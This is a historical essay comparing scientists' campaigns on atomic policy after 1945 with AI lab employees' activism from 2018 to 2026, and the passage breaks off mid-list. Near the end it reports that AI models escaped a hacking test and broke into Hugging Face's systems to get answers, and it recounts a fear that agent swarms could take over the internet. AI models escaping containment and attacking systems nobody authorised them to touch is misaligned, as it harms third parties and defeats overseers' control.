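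The site groups formed a national body, the Federation of Atomic Scientists. Drueding says they had gathered in Washington to found it by 31 October, while the Federation of American Scientists' *Our History* dates the founding to November. Early in 1946 the federation changed "Atomic" in its name to "American" to attract a wider range of supporters, according to its *Striving For A Safer World Since 1945*. It opened a Washington headquarters to coordinate the local groups, and by 1948 it had nearly 2,500 members. SNAC's archive description, *Federation of American Scientists*, calls it a federation of seven associations.

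The scientists' movement got its money from appeals to the public by letter and telegram. In 1946 Einstein became chairman of the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, which raised funds for the movement. This income was never secure, and Drueding lists financial trouble among the reasons the movement had more or less shut down by 1950.

The scientists also campaigned in print. Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted the Franck Report, helped found the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in Chicago at the end of 1945 to warn people what atomic weapons could do. The *Bulletin* printed both the American and Soviet proposals for international control in its July 1946 issue. According to The Nation's *This AI Panic Is Nothing New*, *One World or None*, a collection of essays by Einstein, Oppenheimer and others, became a bestseller that year and then a short film.

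The scientists' most useful ally was Brien McMahon, an ambitious young Democratic senator from Connecticut. He persuaded the Senate to create a Special Committee on Atomic Energy and became its chairman, which took the subject away from Johnson's military committee. On 28 November he spoke at an "Atomic Age Dinner" at the Waldorf-Astoria, where Fermi, Oppenheimer, Szilárd and Urey were among the guests of honour, according to the programme held by Oregon State University. By then Truman had withdrawn his support for the May–Johnson bill, and on 20 December McMahon introduced his own.

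The American Physical Society credits the scientists' lobbying with Truman's change of mind. Gosling says that their opposition slowed the bill, but also that the Republican senator Arthur Vandenberg held it up with a parliamentary manoeuvre. Vandenberg wanted a joint committee of both houses to handle the matter, and McMahon wanted a committee of his own. Senators therefore had reasons to delay the bill that were unrelated to the freedom of physics. The scientists gave them public arguments for delay, but would probably have found the bill much harder to oppose if the Senate had been willing to leave it with Johnson.

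### What the 1946 Act changed

The Senate passed McMahon's bill on 1 June 1946 and the House passed it on 20 July. A House-Senate conference then removed most of the substantive amendments, and Truman signed the bill on 1 August. The table compares the U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) with the bill it replaced.

| | May–Johnson bill, October 1945 | Atomic Energy Act, August 1946 |
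|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Part-time commission with a full-time administrator and deputy | Five full-time commissioners who may hold no other job |
| Removal by the President | At any time, in the "national interest" | Only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance |
| Military role | Officers neither required nor barred | An officer heads the weapons division, and a Military Liaison Committee can appeal to the President |
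| Ownership | Custody of materials and plants, but state ownership not required | The commission owns all fissionable material and all large production plants |
| Secrecy | The commission may make any information secret | Information on weapons, bomb material and atomic power is secret unless the commission releases it |
| Heaviest penalty | Thirty years and $300,000 | Death or life imprisonment |

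Civilian control was the scientists' clearest gain. Commissioners could hold no other job, which excluded serving officers. Groves had wanted part-time commissioners, arguing that more eminent people would accept, and had wanted the armed forces to keep the bombs, but he lost on both points. Nine civilians appointed by the President would advise the commission on scientific and technical matters.

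The Act still gave the armed forces a formal role. The commission had to consult the liaison committee on anything the committee considered military, including the development and storage of bombs and the control of information about them. The committee could appeal decisions to the Secretary of War or of the Navy, and either secretary could refer the matter to the President. The May–Johnson bill had allowed officers to hold posts, while the Act reserved some for them. But those reserved posts carried less power than an officer would have had as administrator under the bill.

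The scientists also got much of what they had asked for on research. The Act directed the commission to support work in universities and private laboratories, and to distribute enough material for independent research. The commission could not use its research contracts to stop scientists from publishing, except where the law required secrecy.

That exception was large, because the Act restricted data on the manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of fissionable material and its use for power. Such "restricted data" was secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even in a private laboratory, until the commission decided otherwise. Passing it on in order to injure the United States or help another country could bring twenty years in prison and a $20,000 fine. If the offender meant to injure the United States, a jury could recommend life imprisonment or death. The fines were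 much smaller than in the May–Johnson bill, but the maximum sentences were far harsher than the ten years in prison that scientists had called excessive.

The Act also required the FBI to investigate the character, associations and loyalty of people who would see restricted data. A scientist's politics and friendships therefore became formal criteria for whether he could do work that required this data. The government later used the clearance system to end Oppenheimer's career as an adviser.

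### The Canadian spy case

In February 1946, while McMahon's committee was at work, news broke of the Soviet spy ring in Canada to which Alan Nunn May had belonged. The news gave Groves an example to support his earlier complaint that McMahon's bill was weak on security. Drueding writes that legislators changed the bill as fears grew, and that opponents portrayed scientists who disagreed with the changes as potential spies.

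The spy case came at a bad time for anyone arguing for openness. In the same few weeks, George Kennan, an American diplomat in Moscow, sent his long telegram warning about Soviet aims, the Soviet Union missed its deadline for withdrawing troops from Iran, and Churchill gave his "Iron Curtain" speech. Congress might well have tightened the bill even without the spy case. But the case damaged the scientists in particular, because a fellow scientist had given away secrets. They usually argued that there was no secret worth keeping, which was true of the basic physics but much less true of a design like the one Fuchs had already handed over.

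The Act also shut out America's allies. It postponed sharing even industrial information until "effective and enforceable safeguards" against its destructive use were devised. The American government hoped to secure such safeguards at the United Nations that summer. Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb, had to continue largely on its own.

### The Acheson–Lilienthal Report

In May 1945, before he became Secretary of State, Byrnes told Szilárd that the bomb might make the Soviet Union easier to deal with. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) report in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that he changed his approach once he saw that the bomb wasn't helping in negotiations. In December he went to Moscow with a plan based on a proposal by Bush. The countries would first exchange scientific information and then accept inspections, and finally the United States would convert its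 bombs to peaceful uses. Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy, which the General Assembly created in January 1946.

Byrnes then asked a committee under his under secretary, Dean Acheson, and David Lilienthal, a former chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority, to work out what the United States should propose. The committee turned to a small group of consultants led by Oppenheimer, the only nuclear physicist among them. The consultants finished their report in March, and somebody leaked it.

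They started from the view that inspection alone would fail. The same uranium and the same reactors can serve a power station or a bomb, so an inspector who found them in a national plant would have to judge what the government intended. The consultants proposed to take the dangerous work away from governments altogether:

1. The United Nations would set up an Atomic Development Authority.
2. The authority would own and run every uranium mine, refinery and plant making bomb material, including Oak Ridge and Hanford.
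3. It would carry out all dangerous research itself, including research on weapons.
4. Countries could run power stations and do peaceful research, under licence and inspection, with "denatured" material that the authority had made unsuitable for bombs.
5. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that if the system collapsed and governments seized them, no country would gain a decisive lead.
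6. Once the authority existed, the United States would hand over its bombs, materials and plants in stages.

This arrangement made an inspector's job much simpler, because any mine or separation plant outside the authority would break the rules, whatever its stated purpose. The fifth step also allowed for the possibility of failure. By giving the authority interesting research to do, the consultants hoped to attract scientists good enough to recognize a violation.

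The scheme was technically flawed because, as Zaidi and Dafoe note, material cannot be denatured in the way the consultants believed. The authority would therefore have sent some governments fuel they could turn into a weapon. The plan also did not address knowledge of how to build bombs, since the United States would still have had the engineers who built them after handing over its last one.

The Franck Report had sketched international controls in a few paragraphs that nobody in power discussed. Nine months later, Oppenheimer was developing similar ideas at the Secretary of State's request. Nuclear Policy 101's *Lecture 5 Part 1* (2021) points out that planners in the 1940s treated the spread of bombs to new countries and the growth of existing arsenals as closely related problems, which helps to explain why the consultants' plan was so ambitious. The associations lobbying from outside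 government had been at odds with Oppenheimer before, but they generally backed the plan.

In a 1946 essay that Byers quotes, the physicist Arthur Compton proposed a world police with an air force carrying atomic bombs. He urged Americans to set it up quickly, while they still had a monopoly on the bomb.

### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

To present the plan, the United States chose Bernard Baruch, a financier in his seventies who did not want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas. He spoke on 14 June 1946 and told the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead", as Williams (2005) recalls. He kept the authority but changed the scheme in four main ways:

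- No country could use its Security Council veto to protect itself from punishment over atomic matters.
- Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", which might include atomic attack.
- The first step would be a survey of resources, including those of the Soviet Union.
- Private industry would do the mining and refining, and the authority would own only the activities that threatened world security.

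Zaidi and Dafoe suggest several possible motives for Baruch besides vanity. He may have wanted to reduce the risk to the United States if the Soviet Union cheated, and to protect business. They describe the survey as a hidden American veto, because the Soviet Union would have to reveal its mines at the start, while the United States gave up little in the early stages and could still withdraw. But the demand to end the Security Council veto would probably have achieved nothing in practice. If a great power broke the agreement, the others could stop it only by threatening war, and they could do that without a vote.

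Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. The Security Council, with its veto, would oversee two committees, one to exchange scientific information and the other to see that countries kept the agreement. Each country would punish violations under its own laws. Only the United States had bombs to destroy, so it would disarm first and then depend on Soviet courts to punish Soviet violations.

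Each government was asking the other to give up its main advantage first. The American advantage was the bomb, and the Soviet advantage was secrecy about its mines, plants and progress towards a bomb. The talks continued until December, when ten countries voted for the American plan and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could not work without the Soviet Union, so diplomats took the abstention as a veto. The United States and the Soviet Union had continued their weapons programmes throughout the talks.

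### Why international control failed

Zaidi and Dafoe argue that several causes were each enough to make the negotiations fail. The American and Soviet governments had distrusted each other since early 1945, and their interests clashed in many parts of the world. By mid-1946, Zaidi and Dafoe argue, American officials had given up whatever hope they had and were negotiating for propaganda. The Soviet side also wanted propaganda, as well as information about the American programme. In Hatz's summary, Zaidi and Dafoe also blame fears for national sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics.

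Boudreaux and colleagues, whose 2025 study Hatz reviews, give the simpler explanation that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like a way to make American dominance permanent. They contrast the plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which the superpowers could agree on because by then each could destroy the other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb.

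Others blame Baruch. Shane Maddock, a historian whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite, thinks Baruch designed the plan as an "obvious propaganda ploy". The foreword to a later House Foreign Affairs Committee study, *The Baruch Plan*, instead calls it "an early, serious attempt" at control. Baruch's terms made it easier for the Soviets to refuse. But the plan he inherited already let the United States keep its bombs until the authority was running, and would have sent foreigners to run mines and factories inside Stalin's Soviet Union. A gentler envoy might have negotiated longer and more politely without reaching an agreement.

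The explanation based on American dominance seems to me too narrow for the same reason, although it identifies a real defect. Removing the advantage to the United States would have made the plan fairer, but it would not have made Stalin any more willing to admit inspectors. He also had the design of the implosion bomb by October 1945, so he had less reason to trade secrecy for a promise. Zaidi and Dafoe's account fits the evidence better, but it is difficult to test because there was only one attempt and the Soviet side is much less well documented.

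### What gave the scientists influence

The scientists' knowledge was as scarce in July 1945 as in October, but it did very little to help the petition. It later got them a hearing from senators who wanted someone to explain fission, but Groves, Bush and Conant could also offer expertise, and three members of the Scientific Panel at first sided with those three men. There is little evidence that the scientists won by threatening to withhold their labour, and many were leaving for universities anyway.

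Public knowledge of the bomb and the freedom to discuss it made a much bigger difference. In July a colonel could stop a petition at Oak Ridge because the existence of a usable bomb was secret. In October officers no longer had that excuse, and a scientist whose director ignored him could go to a newspaper or a senator. Yet the associations failed to secure international control, even though they had both advantages throughout the negotiations with the Soviet Union, as well as a bestselling book and an official plan that was largely Oppenheimer's work.

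A few dozen scientists could change the outcome of the fight over the May–Johnson bill because the law was undecided and American politicians disagreed about it. Congress had to pass something, several senators wanted control of the subject, and the President was not strongly attached to the War Department's draft. At the United Nations, the decision also depended on Stalin, whom the scientists could neither lobby nor embarrass before his own voters. *The Nation* had recognized the difficulty in October 1945, when it wrote that immediate fears of a possible foe were politically stronger than "the more distant fear of atomic destruction".

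By 1946 those fears were also limiting the scientists' political freedom at home. That summer the movement's leaders dismissed Daniel Melcher, who ran its committee for public education. They denied that politics was the reason, but Drueding finds from FBI files that they were trying to remove possible communist influence. From 1947 some of the movement's scientists had trouble getting clearances, and Condon spent years under suspicion of associating with spies, although no inquiry found him guilty of anything. The movement began instructing members in internal memoranda to keep their political opinions carefully separate from scientific facts, much as Compton had wanted in 1945.

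## The hydrogen bomb advice of 1949 and the Oppenheimer hearing of 1954

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave scientists a recognized way to advise the government, which Franck and Szilárd had lacked. The Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee chose Oppenheimer as its chairman. In October 1949 the committee advised against a rush to build the hydrogen bomb. Three months later, Truman ordered the work to go ahead. In 1954 the commission withdrew Oppenheimer's security clearance after a hearing on charges that included his advice on the bomb.

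### How a hydrogen bomb differs

A hydrogen bomb splits heavy nuclei and also fuses light ones, mainly those of deuterium, a form of hydrogen found in ordinary water. Light nuclei fuse only at enormous temperatures, so the designers planned to ignite them with a fission bomb. Tritium, another form of hydrogen, ignites more easily, but reactors had to make it with neutrons that could otherwise have produced plutonium. Deuterium cost cents per gram, and adding more would make the explosion bigger, with no limit except the difficulty of carrying the bomb.

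Scientists called the proposed hydrogen bomb the Super, and few of them held the same view of it for long. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) traces how Oppenheimer and Fermi recommended it in 1944, opposed it on moral grounds in late 1945, and again supported modest research from 1947, after the talks on international control had failed. Little work followed. By Teller's count, three senior physicists spent a combined eleven months on it between 1947 and 1949.

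### The campaign for a crash programme

The Soviet atomic test of August 1949 made work on a hydrogen bomb more urgent. On 5 October Lewis Strauss, one of the five atomic energy commissioners, proposed an effort comparable to the one that had produced the first atomic bomb. Ernest Lawrence and his Berkeley colleague Luis Alvarez went to Washington and told Senator Brien McMahon that the Soviet Union might already be ahead. They pointed out that the Soviet physicist Pyotr Kapitza was an expert on light elements, and that a country behind in ordinary atomic bombs had every reason to try for something bigger. Arthur Compton had reasoned similarly about Germany in 1942, with equally little intelligence. This time the fear was partly justified, since Soviet physicists were working on a hydrogen bomb, though they were not ahead.

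The commission asked its advisers whether the United States would use a Super if it had one, and whether one would be worth two, five or fifty existing bombs. Eight of the nine members met on 28–30 October. The ninth, Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe and had written that he could not conclude that the country should not develop the Super. Unlike Franck's group, which had known almost nothing about military plans, these advisers could question General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Bradley thought the weapon's main value would be psychological.

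### What the committee advised

The report of the General Advisory Committee (1949) recommended studying how to produce more fission material, making atomic bombs usable on the battlefield, and continuing work on "boosted" fission bombs, which contain a little fusion fuel. But all eight members agreed that it would be wrong to commit to an all-out effort on the Super at that moment. They gave the bomb a better than even chance of working within five years, but thought only a full test could show whether it worked. They doubted that it would do more damage for the money than fission bombs. They wrote that it could not be used only on military targets, and would therefore carry "the policy of exterminating civilian populations" much further than the atomic bomb had.

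The members disagreed about whether the United States should give up the weapon whatever the Soviet Union did. James Conant, Oppenheimer, Lee DuBridge, Cyril Smith, Hartley Rowe and Oliver Buckley thought it should. They wrote that a super bomb "should never be produced", because its power had no limit and it might become a weapon of genocide. They argued that an American super bomb would not deter the Soviets from building their own, and that America's large stock of atomic bombs would be an adequate reply if the Soviets attacked with one. They also thought the United States could set an example of limiting war by not building the weapon.

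Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi used even harsher moral language, calling the bomb "an evil thing considered in any light", but their proposal was more cautious. They wanted Truman to announce that starting such a programme was wrong and to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop these weapons. The pledge would need no inspectors, because a country could hardly perfect the bomb without testing it, and other countries could probably detect a test from outside. An American aircraft had just detected the Soviet atomic test that way. The plan therefore avoided demanding access to Soviet territory, which had helped cause the 1946 negotiations to fail. Its weakness was that a government could do years of secret design work before a test revealed it.

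Galison and Bernstein find a gap in both groups' arguments. If atomic bombs were enough to answer a Soviet Super, Fermi and Rabi had no clear reason to make American restraint conditional, and if they were not, the majority's unconditional promise was dangerous. The members also did not explain why they now opposed the programme after supporting slow research for nearly three years. On 21 October Oppenheimer had written to Conant that it "would be folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon". Conant's firm opposition that weekend seems to have done much to change Oppenheimer's mind.

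DuBridge later quantified the Super's military advantage. The radius of a blast grows with the cube root of its energy, so the area it destroys grows with the two-thirds power. A bomb with 1,000 times the energy would destroy only 100 times the area, and DuBridge thought about thirty atomic bombs could do the same job against any realistic target. Each Super would use fission material and reactor time that could have produced eight atomic bombs. After allowing for other costs, he estimated that the Super would be two or three times cheaper for the area destroyed, a real advantage but much smaller than the weapon's reputation suggested.

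### The case for building it

*Memorandum for the President by the United States Atomic Energy Commission* (Lilienthal, 1949) reported on 9 November that the five commissioners were split. Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth opposed developing the hydrogen bomb for the time being. Smyth, who had written the government's public account of the wartime project, argued that the President could more easily reverse a decision to wait than a decision to go ahead at full speed. Gordon Dean and Strauss wanted to approach the Soviets secretly about arms control and to build the bomb if that failed. The memorandum also warned that an all-out programme would need scientists' support, and might not get it unless leading scientists agreed with the policy.

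Strauss (1949), in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, made the opposing case two weeks later. He thought the Soviets could build the bomb and might have started years before. He argued that if America alone renounced it, the Soviets might be the only ones to have it. He doubted that the Kremlin would believe a renunciation and feared that reversing it during a crisis would look like a threat. He also reminded Truman that in June 1945 the Scientific Panel, which included Oppenheimer and Fermi, had called fusion one of the most important subjects for study. McMahon attacked the moral distinction, asking why burning 1,000 square miles with one bomb was worse than burning the same area with 143 smaller ones.

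McMahon's question was a good one, and DuBridge gave perhaps the best answer, that a country already relying on weapons of mass destruction still had no reason to make its moral position worse. But neither this moral argument nor DuBridge's arithmetic showed what Stalin would do. The majority hoped that restraint would influence him. Dean Acheson, by now Secretary of State, asked how anyone could persuade "a paranoid adversary" to disarm by example. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. His view counts heavily against the majority's plan, but less against Fermi and Rabi's, which did not require America to hold back after a Soviet test.

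Teller insisted, as he had in 1945, that scientists should not decide whether to build a weapon. In early 1950 he wrote that the decision belonged to the American people and their representatives, yet he had spent the previous autumn urging members of Congress to support the hydrogen bomb. Rabi thought the weapon's supporters had broken the rules by lobbying, and regretted that the committee's members had simply gone home after their meeting. The supporters could answer that Oppenheimer was lobbying too, and that he had an official channel while they did not.

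### Truman's decision

After a senator mentioned the bomb on television, Truman forbade government employees and scientific advisers to speak about it publicly. Harold Urey and Arthur Compton, who were not government advisers, could still argue for the bomb in January. The committee's members had better access to the government than the lobbyists of 1945, but they could no longer appeal to the public, which had been the lobbyists' main strength.

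Their advice went to a group made up of Acheson, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson and Lilienthal. On 31 January 1950 the group recommended going ahead, though Lilienthal agreed reluctantly, and Truman approved in a seven-minute meeting. *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (Truman, 1950) announced that the commission would "continue its work" on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. Truman had also ordered further secrecy, but he did not announce that order.

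Americans approved of the decision by 73 percent to 18, but about half also said they would have preferred to seek an agreement with the Soviet Union first. By March, 68 percent held that view, though most expected such an attempt to fail. Much of the public therefore held a position close to Fermi and Rabi's, but most people had no way of knowing that two government advisers had proposed it.

Galison and Bernstein find that Truman learned Klaus Fuchs was a spy on 1 February, the day after the decision of 31 January, although *This Day In History* credits the discovery with helping to prompt that decision. The Fuchs case later helped persuade Truman to sign a secret order on 10 March to prepare for mass production of the hydrogen bomb, before anyone knew whether it would work.

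### A new design and a second laboratory

For a few months the memorandum's warning about scientists' support looked accurate. Hans Bethe told Los Alamos that developing the bomb was morally wrong and unwise. The laboratory's director, Norris Bradbury, described Feynman as "pretty definitely 'no'" and complained that Oppenheimer's neutrality was hurting recruitment. After the Korean War began in June 1950, Bethe and other holdouts agreed to consult, though Bethe still hoped to find that the bomb was impossible. Fermi helped with the calculations.

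By then the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had shown that Teller's original design would be extremely hard to ignite. In early 1951 Ulam and Teller found a better one. The old design relied on heat to set off the deuterium. In the new one, radiation from a fission bomb first squeezes a separate capsule of fusion fuel, which burns much more readily when it is dense. Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that the 1949 programme had been "a tortured thing", but that the new one was "technically so sweet" that nobody could argue with it.

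The new design made the weapon more likely, so it ought to have made the moral objection more urgent. Oppenheimer instead dropped his opposition, which suggests his technical doubts had mattered more than the majority's statement implied. But opponents also had respectable reasons to reconsider, since Soviet physicists could probably find the design if American physicists could, and Truman had already decided to go ahead. The United States tested the design at Eniwetok atoll in the Pacific on 1 November 1952. The explosion was about 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

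Teller had quarrelled with Los Alamos over the pace of hydrogen bomb work and wanted a rival laboratory. Most of the General Advisory Committee opposed it because they believed it would divide scarce talent. In a letter published by the State Department, a defence official described "a growing feeling" in his own department that the hydrogen bomb programme needed intensifying. Lawrence offered a site at Livermore, California, and the commission opened the laboratory there in September 1952 as a branch of his Berkeley laboratory. Los Alamos had designed the bomb tested that November. Livermore's first two tests, in 1953, failed, but it soon became a full competitor. The government now had a second group of weapon designers, so reluctance at Los Alamos could no longer hold up a weapon as easily.

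Herbert York, Livermore's first director, later judged in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the men who had opposed the crash programme were basically correct. The dates give his view some support, since the Soviet Union did not test a comparable two-stage bomb until November 1955. The United States might therefore have had time to respond to a Soviet test if it had waited, but nobody could have known that in 1950.

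### The hearing

In November 1953 William Borden, formerly McMahon's chief aide, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. President Dwight Eisenhower ordered officials to withhold secret information from Oppenheimer during the investigation. Strauss, now the commission's chairman, offered him the chance to resign as a consultant, but Oppenheimer chose a hearing. Kenneth Nichols, who as a colonel had handled the Chicago petition in 1945, was now the commission's general manager and signed the list of charges.

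Most of the charges concerned Oppenheimer's Communist friends and relatives before and during the war. The most damaging was about Haakon Chevalier, a friend who had told him in 1943 of a way to pass information to the Soviets. Oppenheimer had refused, but he delayed reporting the conversation and then lied to security officers about it. The last charge was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb, even after Truman's decision, and had discouraged other scientists from working on it.

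A three-man board heard the case in Washington from 12 April to 6 May 1954. The commission's lawyer, Roger Robb, could use secret files that Oppenheimer's lawyers were not allowed to see, and the FBI passed Strauss reports of Oppenheimer's conversations with those lawyers. Robb also questioned Oppenheimer about the advice of 1949. According to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, Oppenheimer said the committee's opposition had not been permanent, and Robb confronted him with the words "should never be produced". The exchange exposed an inconsistency, but it also made a policy recommendation into evidence about whether Oppenheimer was fit to see secrets.

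Bethe, Conant, Fermi and Rabi testified for Oppenheimer. Rabi pointed out that Oppenheimer was only a consultant, and that the government could stop consulting him if it did not want his advice (*In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, ed. Polenberg, 2002). Teller said he believed Oppenheimer was loyal, but that he would rather see the country's vital interests "in hands which I understand better, and therefore trust more". Many physicists shunned Teller for years afterwards.

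The board voted two to one against restoring Oppenheimer's clearance. Its majority called him loyal but found his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing. On 29 June the commission upheld the result four to one, with Smyth dissenting. Strauss's majority opinion relied on Oppenheimer's associations and defects of character rather than the hydrogen bomb.

The bomb nevertheless helps to explain why the case arose. Groves had known about most of the associations when he cleared Oppenheimer in 1943, and so had the commission when it cleared him again in 1947, with Strauss's vote. The lie about Chevalier was a legitimate concern but an old one. Since 1947, however, Oppenheimer had made powerful enemies over weapons policy. In December 2022, 55 years after his death, the Energy Department, the commission's successor, vacated the decision. Granholm (2022), in *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE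 Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision*, said that the process had been flawed and had violated the commission's own regulations.

### Whether advisers fell silent

Some officials wanted scientists to be more careful about what they said. When the Fuchs case broke in 1950, Strauss told the FBI's director that it would make many physicists watch what they said in public. The hearing gave scientists a much stronger reason to be careful, because it showed that an adviser could lose his clearance years after giving unwelcome advice in secret, even though the government had asked for it. Nobody can count how many advisers softened their views as a result, because people who keep quiet leave little evidence.

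The institutions through which scientists advised the government survived the hearing. Minutes of the General Advisory Committee (1954) show its members meeting the commissioners that November and discussing Soviet tests, though not how freely anyone spoke. The evidence is better for the period after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957. Eisenhower then brought a group of scientists into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee and appointed James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as his full-time science adviser. The committee included Rabi and Bethe, who had both opposed the crash programme and defended Oppenheimer, and who could now reach the President without going through Strauss.

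They used that access to argue for a nuclear test ban, which Teller and Strauss opposed. In 1958 Bethe led a study of whether the United States could detect Soviet tests. His friends' pledge in 1949 had depended on the same question. Eisenhower agreed to technical talks with the Soviets that summer and suspended American tests in the autumn. In 1963 a treaty banned tests in the air, in space and under water.

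The hearing therefore ended Oppenheimer's influence but not that of scientists who shared many of his views. Their influence depended on having a President who wanted their advice. Richard Nixon abolished the science committee in 1973, after some of its members had publicly opposed his plans for missile defence and a supersonic airliner.

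## AI lab employees and the pace and use of AI, 2018–2026

Nuclear scientists in the 1950s could influence weapons policy only while a President wanted their advice. AI researchers mostly work for companies, so they have usually put pressure on their own managers first. They can also speak publicly about the technology they build, which nobody at Los Alamos could do before Hiroshima. Since 2018 employees have made one company give up a military contract and another reinstate its chief executive. In July 2026 more than a thousand AI lab employees asked the US government to help develop ways to slow AI down. By December the heads of their companies were asking for limits too, but Congress had passed no law.

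### Protests before 2026

In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, a promise it dropped in February 2025. The protest changed what Google did for several years, but it could not stop Maven because the Pentagon found other contractors. Physicists reluctant to work on the hydrogen bomb had similarly lost much of their leverage when the government opened a second weapons laboratory.

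In November 2023, OpenAI's staff showed how much power they had when they acted together. After the board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was back within five days. Robert Bacher's threat to resign had helped keep Los Alamos civilian, but the OpenAI employees were defending their chief executive against a nonprofit board whose job was to put the company's mission ahead of profit. Many also stood to make money from a coming share sale that the crisis had put at risk.

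The "Right to Warn" letter of June 2024 was much smaller, with 13 signers, all current or former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Six signed anonymously, according to The Hill. They wrote that without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but that confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the companies that might be causing the problem. The Chicago scientists had faced much the same difficulty in 1945, when official channels led through the Army. The signers wanted companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risk. They also wanted protection from retaliation, the South China Morning Post reported in *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*.

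### The dispute over military use

In early 2026 the US Defense Department wanted Anthropic to allow any lawful military use of its models. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that select and attack targets without human control. In late February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. The Defense Department also labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic went to court.

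Hundreds of employees at Anthropic's competitors Google and OpenAI took its side in an open letter. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*, their companies were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement that Anthropic had rejected. The signers wrote that officials were trying to "divide each company with fear that the other will give in". They thought this could work only if employees did not know where people at other companies stood, so they published their names together. Scientists in 1945 had no such remedy. A chemist at Los Alamos could not easily find out how many people in Chicago objected to bombing a city, and the Army stopped the petition at Oak Ridge before everyone willing to sign had done so.

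OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department almost immediately and said the agreement included similar limits. The employees' letter may have made those limits harder to leave out, but it did not keep the companies to a common position.

This episode is the closest parallel in the recent history of AI to the 1945 decision about using the bomb. In both cases the government wanted to make the final decision about how to use something that civilian scientists had built. James Franck had bargained only for a chance to give his opinion, while Anthropic could refuse to supply its product on the government's terms. But Anthropic's leaders made that choice, and employees at Google and OpenAI could only urge their own leaders to do the same. The government also had several suppliers, so it did not need all of them to agree.

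### What "Pacing the Frontier" asked for

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a three-paragraph statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that their companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, which means using AI systems to build better ones. Nobody could predict how much this would speed up progress, but the signers saw a real risk that people would no longer understand or control the results. Society might then need more time. No company or country wanted to slow down alone while its competitors continued, and there was no way to slow everyone together. The signers asked the US government to support international work on the technical and political means to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

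The Franck Report had also called for an international agreement, but it outlined some controls, such as rationing uranium ore. The 2026 signers did not say what their tools would be, who would use them or what would justify using them.

The signatories also did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The blogger Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thinks this was why so many people could sign. Employees could support the request whether they thought the danger was immediate or thought a slowdown might never be necessary.

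The comments that some signers added show how much they disagreed. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared AI that improves AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wanted companies to coordinate to slow the race. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes others who were much less sure. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. The signatures cannot all be counted as votes for a slowdown, just as Colonel Nichols could not rightly count every vote for a "military demonstration" in the Chicago poll as support for the Army's plan.

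### Who signed, and who helped write it

The statement had 1,134 signatures on its first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. A day later the statement's website listed 1,171 signatures, and the programmer Simon Willison recorded 1,324 by 2 August. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; four of his co-founders; the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI; and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer.

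*Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the statement, Meta declined to comment, and Google did not reply to a request for comment in time. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, and that he had already discussed with White House officials the need to slow AI development. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organize the signers.

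The timing also helped, because a week earlier OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models had been working on a set of hacking problems and had inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers. Employees who worried about losing control of AI could now cite a real case, whereas the physicists of June 1945 could only calculate what their weapon would do.

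### From July to December

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further than the statement he had signed and wrote that companies had to slow down how quickly they made their models more capable. He argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, and that in the Hugging Face attack a swarm of AI agents had attacked targets nobody had told them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. An extra year or two would give researchers time to study the models. He thought extra time would have been of little use in 2023, when models were too weak to show the relevant dangers.

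His plan had three steps:

1. Each leading company gives independent evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes cooperation difficult.
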